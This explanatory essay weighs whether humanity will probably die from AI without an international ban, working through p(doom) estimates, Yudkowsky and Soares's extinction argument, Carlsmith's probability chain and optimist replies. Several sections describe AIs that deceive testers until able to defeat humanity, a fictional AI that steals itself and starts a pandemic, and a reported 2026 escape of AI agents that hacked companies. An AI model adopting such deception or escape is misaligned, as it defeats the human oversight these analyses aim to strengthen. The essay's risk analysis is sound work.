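# Is humanity likely to die from AI without major political change, and what does the answer imply for strategy?

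## What does the premise claim?

Several companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are trying to build artificial intelligence (AI) that surpasses people at all mental work. Some researchers, including some at those companies, think such systems could kill everyone. Others think the danger is small. The most pessimistic camp holds that humanity will probably die from AI unless there is major political change, usually meaning an international ban on building the most powerful systems. This claim is called "the premise" here because many people who campaign for a halt reason from it.

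Two people can agree with the claim while meaning quite different things, because it doesn't specify what counts as dying, how likely "probably" is, by what date, or which political changes would be major enough.

### The basic terms

Superintelligence, which nobody has built, is AI much better than the best humans at nearly every mental task. The researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set a higher bar in their book, "smarter than humanity collectively" (quoted in Kraus 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) only has to be at least as good as people at almost all mental tasks. AGI and superintelligence may arrive close together, because AI that can do AI research might design its own successors. Some researchers expect this process to take AI from roughly human level to far beyond it in months or a few years.

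Alignment means making an AI system's goals and conduct match what its developers or humanity intend. Developers and humanity can intend different things, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts guided, allows for several answers to the question of whose values count. Alignment is a research problem because a modern model's behaviour comes from an automated training process, not from code that engineers write line by line. The process adjusts billions of numbers until the model performs well, and nobody can read the model's goals from those numbers.

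In an AI takeover, AI systems gain lasting control over humanity against its will, whether or not people survive. "Loss of control" is a looser term. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses it for cases where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines it more broadly still, on the grounds that enough disruption could leave humans without control even if no AI gains any.

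P(doom) is a person's probability that AI causes a catastrophe for humanity. The term began among researchers and has spread to newspapers and senators' offices, but it has no fixed meaning. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains that some speakers mean literal extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or the loss of control over society. PauseAI, a group campaigning for a pause, also counts a nuclear war that AI causes, or a new biological weapon that kills a large part of the population, in its *List of p(doom) values*. The numbers are personal estimates, not the output of a model. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose own figure of 10–20% is among the most quoted, told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess".

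### A short history

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), announced that the nonprofit's new strategy was "death with dignity". The post was ostensibly an April Fools' joke, but its pessimism was real. Yudkowsky wrote that humanity would not solve alignment, or even try very hard, and that survival was "unattainable". *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply to the post, summarises its practical advice as maximising the log odds of survival. On a log-odds scale, raising the chance of survival from 1% to 2% counts for about as much as raising it from 50% to 67%, so people still have something to work for when the outlook is terrible.

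Politics hardly figured in that slogan, but it was central a year later, when Yudkowsky responded in TIME magazine to a recent open letter proposing a six-month pause on training the largest models. He wrote that the pause would be far too little and called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium with no exceptions for governments or militaries.

Two months after that, a much milder sentence drew much broader support. Hinton, fellow Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the statement in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), which holds that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories gave no probability and asked for no particular policy. Someone who thinks the risk is 2% could sincerely sign the statement, though people sometimes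 cite it as expert backing for the premise.

Yudkowsky and Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. They argue that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like today's methods and understanding, and they propose a treaty to prevent that. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is strong public support for building it and broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely.

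The argument reached a mass audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a post accusing the leading labs of "gambling with our lives". The post had over 110 million views within days, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly agreed with Coxon and put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%.

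### What the claim leaves open

Losing control of AI and dying from it are different outcomes. The same week, Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who had just joined its board, predicted that humanity would permanently lose control of a superintelligence if anyone built one before alignment methods became more reliable. In the post, which Axios quotes, he added that in that event "most people could die". He was confident about the loss of control, but he described the deaths only as a possibility, and of most people rather than everyone. A summary such as "AI expert expects doom" omits both distinctions.

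MIRI's researchers think it is a short step from human disempowerment to extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI capable of permanently disempowering humanity would "plausibly" cause extinction. It might kill people to stop them from building a rival, or as a side effect of pursuing goals that don't include human survival. But that step is a separate claim and needs its own probability. Someone who thinks a takeover is 60% likely, and that half of all takeovers would leave most people alive, should put the probability of mass death by takeover at 30%. On those numbers the premise, taken literally, is false. Few people would find that reassuring. *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, by the philosopher Hilary Greaves, discusses four broad ways of defining existential catastrophe,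 and human extinction is only one of them.

"Probably" is easier to define, since it ordinarily means better than even odds. Yudkowsky is far more confident than that; according to Kraus, he once told a New York Times columnist that the columnist had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. Many others want drastic action without thinking that doom is probable. Scher and colleagues are pessimistic about alignment, but much of their case for a ban is that a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable. Supporting a ban is therefore weak evidence that somebody holds the premise.

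Most quoted figures lack a clear deadline. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, recalls that the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock had two rules for vague experts, which were to tie the forecast to something measurable and to set a date. The date makes a large difference in one of Tetlock's own projects, where AI systems put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. The premise also needs a deadline for the political change, because a treaty signed in 2045 would not help people whom a superintelligence killed in 2035.

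Yudkowsky and Soares mostly avoid dates by arguing that if anyone builds superintelligence, in whatever year, everyone dies. The premise also depends on how likely someone is to build it while governments hold back. A reader might find the book almost wholly convincing and give a 90% chance that a superintelligence would kill everyone, but think that without political change there is only a 50% chance of anyone building one by 2050. Multiplying the two gives a 45% chance that a superintelligence built by 2050 kills everyone, so this reader would narrowly reject the premise for that period while still accepting the book's thesis.

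The vaguest part of the premise is "major political change", which could mean a voluntary slowdown by companies, a national licensing law, a joint international project to build advanced AI, or a verified and enforced agreement between states not to build superintelligence at all. These would achieve very different things. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. An agreement between the United States and China that nobody enforced in other countries might gain a couple of years. So an American moratorium could be a major political change and still, on MIRI's account, fall short of what survival requires.

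The definition of "major political change" affects how many people will accept the premise. If even a modest safety law counts as major change, a world without it has almost no policy at all, and more people would expect disaster there. Defining major change as whatever would be enough to prevent extinction reduces the premise to the near-truism that humanity will probably die unless it does enough to survive. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid both problems by naming a specific policy, the international ban. If the ban is the threshold, ordinary regulation, company safety teams and voluntary commitments don't count as major change, and the pessimist has to argue that they will fail.

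### Overall and conditional estimates

A doctor who expects a patient with a bad infection to take antibiotics may put the chance of death at 5%. Without antibiotics, it might be 50%. The 5% is an overall estimate, which accounts for everything the doctor expects to happen, including treatment, while the 50% is a conditional estimate, which assumes the patient doesn't take antibiotics.

Quoted values of p(doom) are usually overall estimates, and so they already contain the speaker's guess about politics. Three numbers separate the parts. Let q be the chance of the political change, p1 the risk if it happens and p0 the risk if it does not. Then:

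**overall risk = q × p1 + (1 − q) × p0**

The premise claims that p0 is above 50%. Ada and Ben are two invented people who use the same definition of doom and the same deadline.

| | Chance of political change (q) | Risk with it (p1) | Risk without it (p0) | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 80% | 5% | 80% | 20% |
| Ben | 10% | 2% | 22% | 20% |

For Ada the sum is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.20. For Ben it is 0.1 × 0.02 + 0.9 × 0.22 = 0.20. Both would give a p(doom) of 20%, even though Ada accepts the premise and Ben rejects it. Ada's figure is low only because Ada trusts governments to act. If both became certain that major political change would not happen, Ada's estimate would rise to 80% and Ben's to 22%.

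Ada has at least one real counterpart. PauseAI's list includes the group's founder, Joep Meindertsma, at 40%, with a note that the remaining 60% "consists largely of 'we can pause'". The note doesn't give an exact share. If a pause accounts for 50 of those 60 points and would remove the risk entirely, then q is 50% and p0 is 0.40 ÷ 0.50, or 80%. He would then firmly believe the premise, even though his overall estimate is below 50%.

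The formula also links a person's overall risk estimate to whether they hold the premise. Since q × p1 cannot be negative, anyone who puts the overall risk at 10% and holds the premise must think major political change is more than 80% likely. At an overall risk of 20%, the threshold is 60%. Most people who quote 10% are probably not that hopeful about an international ban, so most of them probably reject the premise, though one would have to ask them. Anyone who puts the overall risk above 50% must hold the premise, unless they think political change would increase the risk.

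The three letters are a simplification, because political change comes in degrees and each degree has its own p1. It can also be misleading to read p0 as the effect of governments doing nothing. Governments are more likely to stay passive if the danger looks slight, so the futures without a ban may include many in which AI was never very dangerous. The premise, with its "unless", is a causal claim about what would happen if governments failed to act in the world as it actually is.

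The premise also doesn't settle p1. Someone who expects states to cheat on any ban might put p0 at 95% and p1 at 90%. They would agree that humanity will probably die without political change, but see little point in fighting for it. Yudkowsky came close to despair on every count in his 2022 post. In its April 2024 newsletter, his institute reported growing more pessimistic that humanity would solve alignment in time, but relatively more hopeful about agreements between governments to halt frontier development for a very long time (MIRI, 2024). Greater pessimism about alignment raises p0 and greater hope for agreements raises q, so MIRI's overall estimate could have risen, fallen or stayed the same.

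## Why do some researchers think extinction is the default outcome?

Anyone who holds the premise needs a reason to put p0, the risk if governments don't act, above 50%. The best-known argument for such a high figure is in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Even *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, an AI company's reply to critics who say its work will destroy the world, calls the book the closest thing to a canonical case for doom.

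Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody can build safe superintelligence with today's methods and understanding, though they don't say that it could never be built. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast et al., 2025), a MIRI introduction that Yudkowsky and Soares co-wrote, calls human extinction the "expected outcome" of trying to build superintelligence with today's methods.

### The steps of the argument

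The argument starts from the claim that AI won't stop at the human level. Bensinger and colleagues point to the board game Go, where computers went in about a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. Applying this to science, business and war is an extrapolation, but the two sides don't disagree much about it. In *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, Kaveh (2026) accepts that machines could outdo the best humans at just about everything.

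Yudkowsky and Soares say that companies "grow" these systems rather than craft them. They compare engineers to parents, who know how to make a baby but can't tell from its DNA how it will behave. This step of the argument is an empirical claim, and Kraus, who doubts much of the rest, accepts that modern models remain opaque despite progress in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside them.

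Yudkowsky and Soares then argue that training a system to succeed also trains it to want things. Wanting, in their sense, doesn't require feelings. They say the chess program Stockfish wants to win because it defends its queen and lays traps, and those moves win games. Businesses are now building AI agents that pursue goals with little supervision, because such agents are useful. The evidence for goal-directed behavior is therefore good, but a program that plays to win one game is very different from a superintelligence with lasting aims of its own.

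The book next argues that these aims will be the wrong ones, mainly by analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured organisms that survived and reproduced, yet it produced people who crave ice cream and Doritos. Similarly, a company might reward a model for being helpful and honest and end up with one that has strange goals that nobody chose and that only become visible in new circumstances.

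Even if it didn't hate people, a superintelligence with strange goals would have little use for them, and they take up resources and might build a rival. Yudkowsky and Soares think it would win any conflict as surely as a modern army would beat a cavalry regiment from 1825. Some of their reasons are facts about computers. The switches in chips flip far faster than neurons typically fire, and software can copy itself in minutes. But nobody has observed a contest between humanity and something smarter than all of it, so the prediction about who would win rests on analogy. Three chapters of their book illustrate the prediction but aren't evidence for it. They tell the story of a fictional AI called Sable, which steals a copy of itself, starts a pandemic, invents microscopic self-replicating factories and covers the Earth with power plants.

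Competition gives each developer a reason not to stop. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, thought the company's safety efforts were sincere but that competition made real restraint difficult without wider coordination, according to *We May Only Get One Chance To Stop AI* (Quoth the Raven, 2026), a post in a finance newsletter. Suppose a company believes that its own superintelligence would have a 40% chance of killing everyone, and a rival's a 60% chance. If it is sure that the rival won't stop, it has a reason to get there first. If the rival likewise believes that its own system would be the safer one, both continue with a project that each considers about as likely as not to end the world. This step of the argument is a claim about incentives, so evidence from the industry can bear on it directly.

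People made aircraft and medicines safer by learning from their mistakes, and they might survive these problems if they could do the same with superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that they can't, because the first serious mistake would kill everyone.

### Only one chance

Yudkowsky (2026) defends this claim at length in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (artificial superintelligence). The essay's main examples are three failures unrelated to AI.

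A plan to correct a superintelligence after switching it on fails if the fault lies in the AI's willingness to accept corrections. The Viking 1 Mars lander had a similar weakness. Nobody could go and fix it, but NASA had foreseen that problems might arise and had built it to accept new software by radio. After the lander had worked on Mars for six years, its battery began to degrade, and in November 1982 controllers sent an update to protect the battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could then receive no further corrections, and NASA never regained contact.

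Mars Observer, a later probe, disappeared in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve during the eleven-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had experience from earlier probes, had vacuum chambers for testing and understood the relevant physics very well. But no test on Earth reproduced eleven months of slow leakage in zero gravity.

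Yudkowsky's third case is the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France began building in 1929 based on the lessons of the First World War. The French command left gaps at the forested Ardennes because it expected a German army to take at least three days to get through, and probably a week, so there would be time to move troops there. In 1940 the Germans got through fast enough to win. France had fought many battles it could learn from, but it couldn't fight the war again after losing.

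Some researchers argue that a theory of how to survive alongside AIs that could kill everyone can be tested safely only on weaker AIs. But a sufficiently clever AI will know whether it could defeat humanity, and may behave differently once it can. Yudkowsky compares this to lending somebody ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion. Even if the borrower's character doesn't change, they may repay the ten and steal the billion. We would therefore expect good behaviour in every safe test from both an aligned AI and a misaligned one that is waiting until it can defeat humanity.

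Yudkowsky complains that opponents mistake this argument for a claim that experiments are useless. NASA's testing and knowledge kept Mars Observer from failing much earlier, he says, but they still weren't enough. He also doesn't think gradual progress removes the problem, because the probe travelled to Mars gradually and still failed. Some people suggest building several superintelligences that keep one another in check, but he regards this as one more plan that humanity would have to get right the first time. He observes that a shoe company can design a good shoe by trial and error, but the company itself gets only one try before its money runs out.

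He adds that good engineers in unforgiving fields succeed partly by turning down impossible jobs. If someone asked an aerospace engineer for a contagious virus that made people immortal, the engineer would refuse, because NASA's procedures don't help when science lacks an adequate theory of what such a virus would look like. Yudkowsky thinks a request for superintelligence is even more hopeless, since biologists understand ageing much better than anyone understands how language models think.

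If an AI can kill everyone and does, there will be no second attempt, which is close to a truism. It is harder to establish that the change from safe tests to the real thing will be too large for the lessons to carry over. Yudkowsky considers it obvious that this change will be much larger than the one from a test chamber to space, but he supports this with comparisons, not measurements. One commenter under the essay objects that it shows only how a problem can be extremely hard despite some reassuring features, a much weaker position than Yudkowsky's. Another remarks that humanity sometimes gets things right on the first critical try. Viking 1, for example, landed safely on Mars and worked for six years.

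### The comparison with evolution

The book relies heavily on human evolution, which is a single case. That case does show that a process selecting for one result can produce minds that want something else. But as Kraus points out, no engineer oversaw evolution. AI developers can pause training, examine the model, test it and change it. Their companies also need useful products and have to obey laws such as the EU's AI Act.

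Yudkowsky and Soares reply that researchers who look inside a model and see a problem may still be unable to fix it. Their ice cream example is also stronger than it first looks. A taste for sugar and fat did little harm until people could build supermarkets, so the mismatch between that taste and what evolution selected for stayed hidden for most of human history. An AI's unwanted goals might also stay hidden until it had options that it never had in testing.

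The example is less helpful for judging how far an AI's goals would miss their target. People eat badly, but most still want to live, and many want children. A superintelligence that missed by a similar margin might be a catastrophe or merely a disappointment. Yudkowsky expects any superintelligence to understand what people want, but worries about whether it would care, so the ability of today's models to discuss human values at length doesn't settle the matter.

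Other comparisons in the book have similar problems. The book's online supplement concedes that some analogies make alignment look easier, then lists ways in which superintelligence would be harder to handle than nuclear weapons, which don't copy or improve themselves. Kraus answers that this is just another analogy, and that one could equally say nuclear weapons descend from lethal explosives while superintelligence descends from fairly harmless chatbots. Collier's *More Was Possible* is harsher, complaining of examples that don't quite make sense and premises that the book never fully explains. These critics have shown that the book doesn't prove its conclusion, but they haven't shown that training will produce what developers intend. A developer about to build something irreversible arguably needs positive evidence that it will.

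### From the wrong goals to killing everyone

A misaligned AI would kill everyone only if it had a motive and the means. An AI that wants as much as possible of something has the clearest motive, since nearly any such goal gives it a use for the land, energy and materials that people need. An AI with limited aims, or with a slight preference for keeping people around, might let them live. The argument therefore holds only if the AI's goals are ambitious and give almost no weight to human survival.

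As for the means, Kraus objects that intelligence isn't the same as power. In the Sable story, people could have stopped the AI at every obstacle it gets past. Better security could have prevented the model's theft or protected the biological laboratories. The developers could have taken it more seriously when the AI started thinking in a language their tools couldn't interpret. Cheap, fast models could have read everything it wrote and looked for signs of malice. A real superintelligence might face billions of other capable AIs as well as billions of people.

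The authors answer that the other AIs would not help, because nobody would know how to make them side with humans either. In *Irretrievability*, Yudkowsky adds that superintelligences could negotiate how to divide the gains among themselves and would have no reason to spare the Earth out of respect for human law. This answer holds only if alignment fails almost everywhere. If developers aligned even a fair share of the AIs, the misaligned ones would have powerful opponents.

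Kaveh, a physicist and science fiction writer, thinks extinction scenarios have their priorities backwards because they spend tens of thousands of words on computer science and only two or three vague paragraphs on the actual killing. In chess, it's reasonable to predict that the stronger player will win without knowing how. Kaveh argues that the physical world is different, because hauling enough material to build a machine civilisation takes a long time and nobody could secretly prepare an attack on the whole planet. Kaveh's main target is *AI 2027*, a scenario in which an AI kills everyone in 2030 because people are in the way of its factories and solar panels.

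These points count heavily against extinction by 2030, but less against extinction later. An AI that could wait wouldn't need to build factories in secret if companies and governments built them for ordinary commercial reasons and let AI run them. Once AI systems operated most of the world's infrastructure, they could do enormous damage by turning on people all at once. Kaveh's objection would then mean that people have more time, but they would be safe only if they used it well.

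### Do lessons from weaker systems carry over?

On the hopeful view, AI will improve gradually, with many stages between a failure that leaks someone's data and one that kills everyone. Any tendency to deceive people or resist correction should appear early and do visible harm, and researchers can work on it. An alignment method that works on one generation of models is unlikely to fail completely on the next.

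Yudkowsky and Soares expect a break between AIs weak enough to study safely and the first AIs so powerful that a failure would be final. Kraus objects that they don't explain why this break should be so clean. Perhaps they assume that machine intelligence will leap ahead after some threshold, as human intelligence leapt past that of chimpanzees. Without such a leap, Kraus thinks, researchers could use each generation of AI to make the next one safer. A commenter under *Irretrievability* cites the lesson from Tetlock's work on forecasting that almost nothing is truly unique, and wants a specific argument before believing in a sudden jump.

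Even if abilities grow smoothly, though, lessons from weaker AIs could stop applying to stronger ones. Suppose misaligned AIs reliably hide their intentions once they pass a certain level of ability, well below the level needed to take over. Researchers could then study deception only in AIs that were bad at it, and would have to hope their findings applied to the skilled ones. And they couldn't tell from test results whether training had stopped an AI from deceiving or taught it to deceive better. Companies might also be too rushed to study many different systems.

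In the same discussion the alignment researcher Sam Marks sets out a position that is easier to put into numbers. At each level of capability, Marks writes, there is some probability of an irrecoverable catastrophe, and work with weaker AIs beforehand can substantially reduce it. The process repeats a finite number of times, until either a catastrophe happens or humanity hands over to AIs that can manage the situation properly. If there are n dangerous rounds and each has the same probability f of ending in catastrophe, then:

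**total risk = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ**

Ten rounds with a 2% risk in each give a total risk of about 18%, or about 65% if the risk in each is 10%. These figures are invented, but they show how two people could agree that there are critical tries and still disagree about whether humanity will probably die. Marks thinks that Yudkowsky's writing accounts poorly for preparatory work with weaker AIs, and that the essay does nothing to resolve this disagreement. That criticism seems fair. Yudkowsky shows that experience with weaker systems might not be enough, but the essay gives readers no way to estimate how far short it will fall.

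Much of the hope for such preparation depends on getting AIs to do alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares respond that an AI able to find a solution by itself would already be too clever and dangerous to trust, and that people "simply can't tell" which proposed solutions are right. Kraus finds it hard to rule out a middle stage, in which AIs are capable enough to have useful ideas and aligned enough not to kill anyone. Another commenter expects most of the danger to come from handing the work to AIs that won't do it well. If the handover is the plan, it is also unclear which event is the "one chance". It could be the handover as a whole, the moment when existing AIs could seize power by acting together, or the switching on of the superintelligence they eventually build.

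### The argument a year later

Kraus's third unsettled question, after the difficulty of alignment and the likelihood of a successful takeover, is what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman AI. In the Sable story, the developers skip serious safety testing, there are no meaningful regulations, and intelligence agencies blame the AI's cyberattacks on human hackers. Kraus found these assumptions unrealistic in December 2025 and even less plausible for a world with more advanced AI. Yudkowsky and Soares had already argued that humanity isn't good at responding to shocks.

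On the book's first anniversary, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) reported in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* that Anthropic had found by March that a model had the hacking ability of a nation state. By their account, AI agents began to break loose inside OpenAI in May, soon reached the internet, and started hacking other companies in July. OpenAI did not give even a partial account until the end of that month, and in August outside investigators showed that the events had been much worse than its first announcements implied. The day before the anniversary, Soares (2026), in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, urged readers to act on the warning signs immediately.

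These events make it harder to describe the precursors of superintelligence as harmless chatbots. They also make carelessness at a leading developer seem less contrived than it did when Kraus wrote. But in the Sable story nobody ever works out that an AI is responsible, whereas in this case the public knew within months. The episode also fits the hopeful prediction that misaligned AIs will reveal themselves while people can still stop them. It would support Yudkowsky and Soares more strongly if companies and governments did little in response to the warning.

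Mechanize's charge that the case for doom is unfalsifiable applies to some steps more than others. Researchers can check whether training gives models goals that nobody intended, and whether models behave differently when they think someone is testing them. But no safe experiment can show what an AI would do once it could kill everyone. A long run of good behaviour would reassure most people, but Yudkowsky could say that it was only to be expected from weak systems. He could still be right, but the most important step has to rest on reasoning, so near-certainty about it is hard to justify.

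### What follows if the argument is right

Reaching the premise takes high confidence at every step. Take four claims: a superintelligence built with current methods would have the wrong goals, those goals would give it reason to kill everyone, it would succeed, and nobody would find a remedy in time. Somebody who gives each claim a 90% chance, assuming the ones before it are true, should put the chance of all four at about 66%. At 80% each, the figure is about 41%. So a modest difference in confidence can put two people on opposite sides of the premise, even if both are sure that somebody will build a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares are much surer of each step than these percentages. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, the reviewer recalls asking MIRI why it deserved funding ahead of better-connected groups. The answer was "moral clarity", and the reviewer says most people in the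 field are uncertain.

If the argument is right, p0 is high because companies will keep working until one of them builds superintelligence. If one company stops, its rivals will continue. But on this account, ending competition wouldn't be enough, because even careful developers with no rivals would have only one try at building superintelligence safely, which nobody knows how to do. MIRI (2025) considers moving all frontier development to one project under tight international control, with a ban on everyone else, and concludes that "by far the likeliest outcome of this is that we all die". The remaining option is not to build it, which requires governments to act, so MIRI calls for an international ban.

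This conclusion depends heavily on the "one chance" step. Someone could accept that training produces the wrong goals and that a misaligned superintelligence would be deadly, but agree with Marks about preparation. Marks lists the time available with weaker systems as one factor in how well preparation works. On that view, laws that only slowed development could also lower the risk, if researchers used the extra time well.

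## Why do others expect humanity to survive without drastic political change?

Many people are still frightened even though they put p0, the risk if governments don't act, at 50% or lower. Some expect companies to get alignment roughly right while making products that work. Others put the danger as high as one in four but think many modest efforts could keep reducing it. Still others doubt that AI will change the world fast enough to escape control.

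### Alignment by ordinary effort

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, rejects the comparison between training and evolution that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on. According to UnHerd, Pope believes training is much more like human learning, so developers are unlikely to give an AI weird and dangerous values by accident. Evolution changes genes, which only set up a brain, whereas learning gradually changes the brain itself in response to what a person does. Training changes a model's network in a similar way to learning. Pope and a colleague, Nora Belrose, argue that AI "is easy to control" and put the chance of a catastrophic takeover at roughly 1%.

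Children mostly pick up the values of the people around them, which favours Pope's comparison. But evolution has already fitted children's brains for living with other people, whereas a model starts with random numbers and then learns from an enormous amount of human writing. Nobody knows how far learning from human writing makes up for the difference.

An AI with odd values might still lack the ambition to kill everyone. Yudkowsky has argued in the past, however, that there are mathematical reasons for intelligent agents to tend towards maximising something. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples. A trader could charge it a penny for each swap and repeat the cycle until it had no money left. Certain theorems show that if nobody can exploit an agent in this way, and it meets a few other conditions, it must act as if it were maximising the expected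 value of something.

Many philosophers know these theorems and reject their conditions. The theorems also don't determine what the agent maximises, which could be as harmless as following instructions and then stopping. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah has pointed out that the theorems don't show that an agent must care about the state of the world. So intelligence alone need not lead to unlimited ambition. This is less reassuring if companies train ambition into their products to meet demand for agents that can run long projects.

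One blogger who reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* turned this sort of optimism into numbers. The blogger lists five ways in which humanity might escape, and gives each a probability on the assumption that the others fail. There is a 10% chance that nobody builds superintelligent agents, and a 70% chance that today's training methods avoid catastrophic misalignment. If they don't, there is a 70% chance that researchers solve alignment some other way. There is a 60% chance that a near miss frightens people into shutting the technology down, and a 20% chance that the AI can't kill or disempower everyone anyway. Disaster happens only if all five fail:

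**0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 2.6%**

The second 70% depends on several techniques. Researchers can stage fake opportunities to seize power and see whether a model takes them, or train it to be cautious and unambitious. They might build a lie detector by training some models to lie as well as possible, then looking for signs of lying in their behaviour and internal workings. They could also use moderately intelligent AIs to check and adjust more intelligent ones. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that any of these techniques would work on a superintelligence, but the blogger's argument requires them to work only most of the time.

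The blogger's 60% estimate for a shutdown is largely a prediction about politics. Before any AI could take over the world, the blogger expects weaker ones to try and fail, perhaps in a disaster worse than Chernobyl, and expects governments to respond with a ban. But a ban is the very political change that humanity needs according to the premise. Without the possibility of a shutdown, the risk rises to 6.5%, which is the figure to compare with the premise. It is still far below 50%, so the blogger can reject the premise without relying on governments. The result depends mainly on the two estimates for alignment. Lowering each from 70% to 10% would raise the risk to 58%.

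The escape of OpenAI's agents in 2026 hasn't led to a ban. But it was far milder than the disasters the blogger had in mind, so it is weak evidence about how governments would respond to one.

### Multiplying the steps

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), which predates the book, sets out a more careful chain of probabilities. It divides the danger into six claims about the period up to 2070. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, gave each claim a probability assuming the earlier ones were true.

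| Claim | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that makes plans, understands power and beats the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned versions are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
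| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%. His low and high guesses for the six claims gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and in May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. That estimate is for humanity permanently losing power, which people might survive. It also allows for the laws, product recalls and international agreements that early failures might provoke, so his p0 would be higher.

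AI progress since 2021 bears mainly on the first two claims. Someone who now considers both certain, and keeps Carlsmith's original numbers for the other four, would get 9.9%. That only doubles his estimate, because most of his doubt was about alignment and about whether people could contain a failure.

A chain of six steps, each 80% likely, has a probability of 0.8⁶, or about 26%. If each step is 95% likely, the probability is 0.95⁶, or about 74%. For the whole chain to be more than 50% likely, the steps have to average about 89%.

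Yudkowsky calls this way of arguing the "multiple-stage fallacy". One problem with it is that the steps may not be independent. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy, and each of six steps towards disaster has a 90% chance of happening if it is hard and a 10% chance if it is easy. Each step then has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying the six together gives a 1.6% chance of disaster. But all six depend on how hard alignment is, so the correct probability is about half of 0.9⁶, or 27%.

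Multiplication still gives the right answer if each probability takes the earlier steps into account. In this example, once the first step has happened, alignment is probably hard, and the chance of the second step rises from 50% to 82%. Carlsmith and the blogger both tried to estimate such probabilities, but Carlsmith concedes that it may be hard to imagine properly what one would believe if the earlier steps came true. This difficulty may have affected the blogger's second 70%. If ordinary training failed to align a superintelligence, that would be evidence that alignment was hard, and researchers' chance of finding another solution might be much lower than 70%. Lowering it to 30% raises the blogger's risk without a shutdown from 6.5% to about 15%.

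Long chains of claims have two other weaknesses. People hesitate to give any claim a probability of 99%, so dividing an argument into more claims tends to lower the overall probability. A chain may also omit other routes to the same disaster. Carlsmith accepts that his figure is a lower bound for this reason. For example, somebody might build a dangerous system out of curiosity even if the incentives were weak. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases, but he leaves out disasters in which people use AI to seize power. The blogger puts the risk of AI causing extinction or permanent disempowerment in ways other than misalignment at about 8%, three times the figure for misalignment.

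Carlsmith replies that a short argument can hide steps, just as a long one can exaggerate them, and that some events do need many things to happen first. He also rewrote his argument with three claims, giving them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admits this is a weak check, because by then he was used to thinking in terms of the original six claims.

The method can also produce pessimistic estimates. Someone could list six things that must go right for humanity to survive, such as sound alignment methods, careful companies and secure data centres. If each had an 80% chance of going right, humanity's chance of survival would be 26%. Neither list proves much until somebody shows that every item on it is necessary. Carlsmith offered his numbers mainly to help people find where they disagree, and the numbers are more useful for that than for settling whether the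 risk is 5% or 50%.

### Serious risk without doom by default

UnHerd reports that Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, calls himself a "boring moderate" because he puts the chance of AI killing everyone below 25%. Unless he thinks major political change is more likely than not, his p0 must be below 50%.

People who see the risk this way may want a playbook more than a plan. A plan suits a situation where failure is nearly certain unless several unlikely things go right. A playbook is a set of measures that each help somewhat, whether or not the others succeed. The case for a playbook starts from the possibility that humanity gets lucky and the first roughly human-level AIs are easy to align, even if safety research grows no further and makes no surprising discoveries. If training seldom rewards an AI for deceiving its supervisors, it may learn to do what they intend. Developers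 could then use those AIs to align later ones and to defend against misaligned ones, so a small lead for careful developers could grow into a large one.

Better alignment methods would improve these odds. Safety standards would help too, even if they were voluntary and easy to game, because a company that broke them would risk bad publicity and unhappy staff. Once several leading companies had signed up, the others would look odd for refusing, and governments might copy the standards into law. A careful company with a lead of several months could use the time to have AIs do safety research. With better security, a rival might need months to steal a powerful model.

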